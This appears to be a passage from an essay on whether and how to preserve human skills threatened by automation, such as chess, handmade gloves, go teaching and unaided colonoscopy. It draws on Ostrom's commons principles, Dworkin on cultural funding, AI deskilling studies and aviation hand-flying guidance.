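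Ostrom found that a well-designed rule can make monitoring almost effortless. When farmers take turns with irrigation water, the next farmer waits nearby and will notice if the current one runs over. Similarly, in over-the-board chess, the opponent sits across the table and has good reason to notice frequent trips to the toilet. But a buyer of handmade gloves doesn't see the maker at work, so members of a guild could inspect one another's workshops in rotation. They would have a reason to do so, because makers who work by hand lose sales to one who secretly uses machines.

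Opponents are less useful as monitors online, even if they have a strong program. *We will happily disempower ourselves* (Collins, 2026) quotes the go teacher Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, who says that players who check a suspicious game with their own AI come to agree with the program, decide that its move was the natural one anyway, and underestimate the chance that somebody cheated.

Monitoring also reassures honest people. Most of the farmers and herders in Ostrom's cases kept the rules as long as they believed others did, because they didn't want to be the only ones. A federation can encourage this belief by publishing the results of all its checks as well as its convictions. If it reports 400 random searches and no hidden phones, honest players have some reason to think they aren't at a disadvantage. Wild accusations have the opposite effect, since a player who thinks half the field is cheating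 has less reason not to cheat.

In many of these communities, a first offender paid a fine smaller than the gain from the offence. The fine showed that somebody had noticed, and repeat offenders faced heavier penalties, up to expulsion. This approach suits a forgotten phone or a late declaration of AI use. It doesn't suit deliberate engine use, because a player caught once may have used an engine in ten earlier games without leaving a trace, whereas each extra tree a villager cuts leaves a stump.

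In 1990, Ostrom called her list of design principles "still quite speculative". In a later chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she reported that 24 of 33 papers testing the list gave it moderate or strong support, and only one strongly contradicted it. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) assessed the evidence for the principles across 91 studies. These studies concern natural resources, so they are only indirect evidence about reserving activities such as making gloves or playing go.

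### Where the comparison with fisheries fails

Catching a fish leaves fewer for everyone else, but playing chess doesn't use up any chess. Fisheries collapse from overuse, whereas crafts usually disappear because too few people practise them. Strict limits on who can take part can therefore save a fishery but harm a craft, by keeping out people who might have taken it up. Cheating, however, depletes trust in a tournament much as overgrazing depletes a shared pasture.

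The communities Ostrom studied could also keep strangers out, at least some of the time. Hand weavers can't exclude a distant factory, and its owner has no reason to care what they think. Ostrom's families expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, so they had reason to protect their reputations, whereas an online player can return the next week under a new name. Her principles are therefore more useful to chess clubs and small local crafts than to large websites and makers of plain cloth.

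### The case for deliberate governance

People can lose a practice that none of them wanted to lose. Suppose a Go teacher has 24 pupils and needs 20 to pay the rent. Every pupil would be sorry if the school closed, but each finds it easier to study at home with a free program, and one pupil leaving wouldn't close the school. Once five have left, the school closes, and the 19 who stayed lose it too. A subsidy, or a rule that pupils pay for a year in advance, might have left all 24 better off by their own standards.

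Collins, who recognises many of his own students in the go players who came to rely on engines, warns against underestimating "the path of least resistance". But the easier path is sometimes better. If the pupils learn as much at home and don't miss each other, the school closed because they had found something better. One way to tell is to ask whether they would vote for a rule that also bound them. People who want the school to exist but won't commit to attending probably value it less than they say.

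Lost skills can also be hard to rebuild, though the difficulty varies a great deal. Steve Overthrow revived sieve making in about two years. A strong go profession would be much harder to bring back with a grant, because it needs teachers, rivals and children who start young. Since nobody knows what later generations will want, a government has some reason to keep at least a few teachers of each skill, much as seed banks keep varieties that few farmers grow.

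*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) adds that people may stop learning a skill before machines can replace it. Students and employers who expect automation have less reason to pay for training. Fewer people then have the skill, which makes automation more necessary.

Their main, broader argument is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative, while one with large oil revenues can more easily ignore them. If AI does the work and generates the revenue, people may gradually lose this influence even if no AI tries to seize power. Losing influence in one area also leads to losing it in others, because companies that no longer need workers can spend their wealth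 on influencing laws and public opinion.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks reasonable for now, because AI has improved a great deal since Kulveit and colleagues wrote.

Even if they are right, reserving chess or weaving would do little to help. People have this kind of influence because others need their work, and no government needs a chess tournament. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution gives the state economic leverage over the people it supports, so a weaver who lives on a state grant may have less influence than one who pays taxes. Their argument better supports reserving authority for people, as Schneier proposes for value judgements, especially in jobs where a person can refuse an order, such as those in the police and the army.

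Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation in key sectors. But they expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more companies gain by evading it. A country that adopts limits on its own may also fall behind those that don't.

### The case against

Adults may reasonably prefer the easier way, and buying a machine-made bowl harms nobody. Officials should not impose handwork on people because they think it builds character. This objection doesn't apply to a tournament rule, because players consent to it when they enter. It mostly doesn't apply to a training grant either, although taxpayers have to pay for it. India's ban restricts people who never consented, but its defenders justify it by the weavers' poverty, not by any benefit to character.

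Established practitioners may write the rules to suit themselves. A guild's members can define "handmade" as whatever they already do and deny the label to newcomers. Outsiders are badly placed to object if MacIntyre is right that only people with experience of a practice can judge its internal goods. Ostrom saw a similar danger where a local elite made most of the decisions. A guild can reduce this risk by giving trainees and buyers seats on the body that writes the rules, and by admitting anyone who passes a published test of skill.

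Most reserves also cost consumers something. People who buy Harris Tweed choose to pay extra, but towel buyers in India have no such choice under the country's handloom law. This makes voluntary labels much easier to defend than bans.

A strict rule against aids can also exclude people who need them, such as a glove maker with arthritis who can't stitch without a powered tool. Exemptions help only if people can get them quickly and privately, since few will want to argue about their health in front of their competitors.

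Chess is the best evidence that a reserve can do without a government plan. Federations, sponsors and commercial sites kept human tournaments going after Deep Blue, and online play has since boomed. Federations do get some help from the state, as when a Seoul court sentenced a go player for cheating. But amateurs play chess without being paid, and one champion can entertain a million people at once, whereas a glove maker has to make and sell every pair. Chess therefore shows that people will keep up a practice they enjoy, but it is much weaker evidence about work they do for the income.

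### Whether a neutral state may pay

Many liberals think a government should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. It would then have no right to tax people who like football to support people who like lacemaking. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who defended such neutrality, argued in *Can a Liberal State Support Art?* (1985) that a liberal government could still pay for culture.

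Dworkin first considered an economic argument for public funding of the arts. Everyone benefits from clean air whether or not they pay for it, so a government can fairly charge everyone. Art might be similar, since ideas from opera and serious fiction end up in popular songs and films. He thought this argument was of limited use because people get their tastes from the culture they grow up in, so nobody can say what a later generation would have paid for a culture it never knew.

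He himself argued that people should consider themselves "trustees for protecting the richness of our culture" on behalf of those who come later. He cared about the range of things a culture lets people value, not about any particular opera or painting. On this view, a government that pays a lacemaker to teach is making sure that somebody born in 2040 can still choose to learn lacemaking, without declaring that lace is better than football.

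Critics reply that people who dislike what the state funds still have to pay for it, and that officials have to decide which options make a culture richer. *Liberal neutrality or liberal tolerance?* notes a common criticism of neutrality, that it is hard to reconcile with liberals' commitment to supporting culture. A government may at least be able to avoid ranking crafts by offering the same sum to any endangered skill that ten people had signed up to learn, so that learners would choose between lacemaking and glovemaking themselves.

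Dworkin's argument supports paying teachers, keeping old tools and filming the last people who know how to do a job, because these preserve options. But it is a poor reason to ban power looms, since a ban takes options away from manufacturers and buyers.

### Unaided skill as insurance

A decline in professional go would hurt its players and followers most. But if doctors can no longer find a growth without a program, their patients lose, and patients cannot tell beforehand which doctors have kept the skill, so someone else has to set a minimum standard on their behalf.

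Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this kind of loss. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marked suspicious spots on the screen. The system switched on or off according to the date, so doctors there worked both with and without it.

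Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

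The study has no control group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Hurried doctors may miss more, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

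Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers that missing record important. After statistical adjustments, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower than before, but she thinks some differences between the two groups of patients probably remained.

The results for examinations with AI are also hard to interpret. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Their skill may have declined too much for the AI to make up for it, or a change in patients or workload may have lowered the rate both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 examinations.

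*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this kind of deskilling only in the Polish study. A later Norwegian trial had a more reassuring result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

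The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent after giving it up. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but by then they had practised for well over a year longer and had a somewhat different mix of patients. Neither change was statistically significant, but the estimate for the experienced doctors is imprecise and doesn't rule out a fall of about five percentage points.

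Both results could be right. The Polish doctors switched back and forth, so on a day without AI they may still have been waiting for it to mark something. The Norwegians had given it up altogether and had time to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may be temporary. If so, a hospital whose AI breaks down would be at greatest risk in the first few days, when doctors are still used to having it.

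Having doctors work without AI to maintain their skill can also harm patients. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without, although her own hospital saw no benefit. Suppose a hospital performs 10,000 colonoscopies a year and its AI is out of order for 1 percent of them. If unaided detection has dropped by six points, doctors will miss adenomas in six more patients. Now suppose the hospital prevents that drop by switching off a working AI for 5 percent of patients. If the AI raises detection by eight points, doctors will miss adenomas in 40 more patients. Practising on recordings would be much safer, as would having the doctor look unaided first and then go over the same stretch of bowel with the AI.

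Airlines have dealt with this problem for longer. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), advice from the US aviation regulator, makes each pilot responsible for being "fully capable of manually flying the aircraft". The regulator asks airlines to identify suitable opportunities for hand flying on ordinary flights and to review their policies regularly. It also encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, according to a passage bLizZuE posted on a pilots' forum in *AC 120-123*.

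US regulations require training in manual flight, but the advice on hand flying with passengers on board isn't binding, so airlines largely decide how much of it pilots do. The European regulator, EASA, also recommends a balance between automation and hand flying but doesn't require it. A working group on manual flight for the FAA cites a NASA study which concluded that mental skills, such as navigating and recognising failures, fade quickly without practice. Pilots who practise only steering may therefore be neglecting the skills that need more practice.

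Pilots can practise more safely than doctors can. They can fly by hand on a clear day, with a colleague watching and the autopilot available, and rehearse emergencies in a simulator. A regulator could therefore reasonably require some hand flying, but a similar rule for colonoscopy would need better evidence and a way to protect patients.

### One procedure for a league, a craft and a hospital

Suppose a city chess league, a group of glove makers and a hospital are each considering a reserve. They can all ask the same four questions.

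| Question | Chess league | Hand-stitched gloves | Colonoscopy without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses without a rule? | Players who want a fair game | Hand makers, and buyers who trust false labels | Patients whose examination falls on a day when the AI fails |
| Can anyone detect a breach? | Often in the hall, seldom online | In the workshop, but not reliably from the glove | Yes, from practice records and test scores |
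| Who pays? | Members | Buyers, perhaps with a grant for trainees | The hospital |
| When is the next review? | At the end of the season | After three years | Every year, and whenever the AI changes |

The chess league can decide for itself, because its members bear nearly all of the loss. They could vote that phones must stay switched off in bags and that a player with a phone in a pocket loses the game. A small league has no statistician, so it should refer suspected engine use to the national federation. At the end of the season, the secretary should report the number of checks and complaints. If most complaints are about online games and hardly any of those are clearly resolved, the league could stop counting online games towards the title.

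The glove makers should first find out whether enough customers will pay extra for handmade gloves. If they will, a label could promise that a person cut and stitched the leather by hand, while allowing machines to tan it and make the patterns. The makers could run the scheme through a committee that includes a trainee and a buyer. Sales records would help the committee decide which workshops to visit. If a skilled person can stitch two pairs a day and works 240 days a year, that makes 480 pairs, so the committee could ask a maker who works alone and sells 1,500 to explain the difference.

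After three years, the makers should compare the extra income with the extra labour and count the trainees. If the label hasn't covered its costs, they should drop it and ask a charity to pay for one or two people to learn the skill. Most people who buy gloves just want warm hands, so the makers shouldn't ask for a ban on factory gloves.

The hospital's doctors shouldn't decide alone, since patients bear the loss and the doctors would have to do the extra work. The board should set the rule with advice from patients, and the health regulator should check that it exists. Each doctor might examine 50 recordings a year without AI markings, including some with adenomas that other doctors have confirmed. Doctors wouldn't practise handling the instrument this way, but they do that every day with the AI switched on.

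The hospital should be careful with individual scores. A doctor who normally judges 80 percent of recordings correctly would average 40 out of 50, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so a score of 36 could easily be bad luck. The average for 20 doctors, based on 1,000 recordings, would show a general decline much more reliably. At each review, the board should also consider cheaper protection. If a second AI system could take over within seconds when the main one failed, patients would rarely have to rely on a doctor's unaided eye, and the hospital could cut back the practice sessions.
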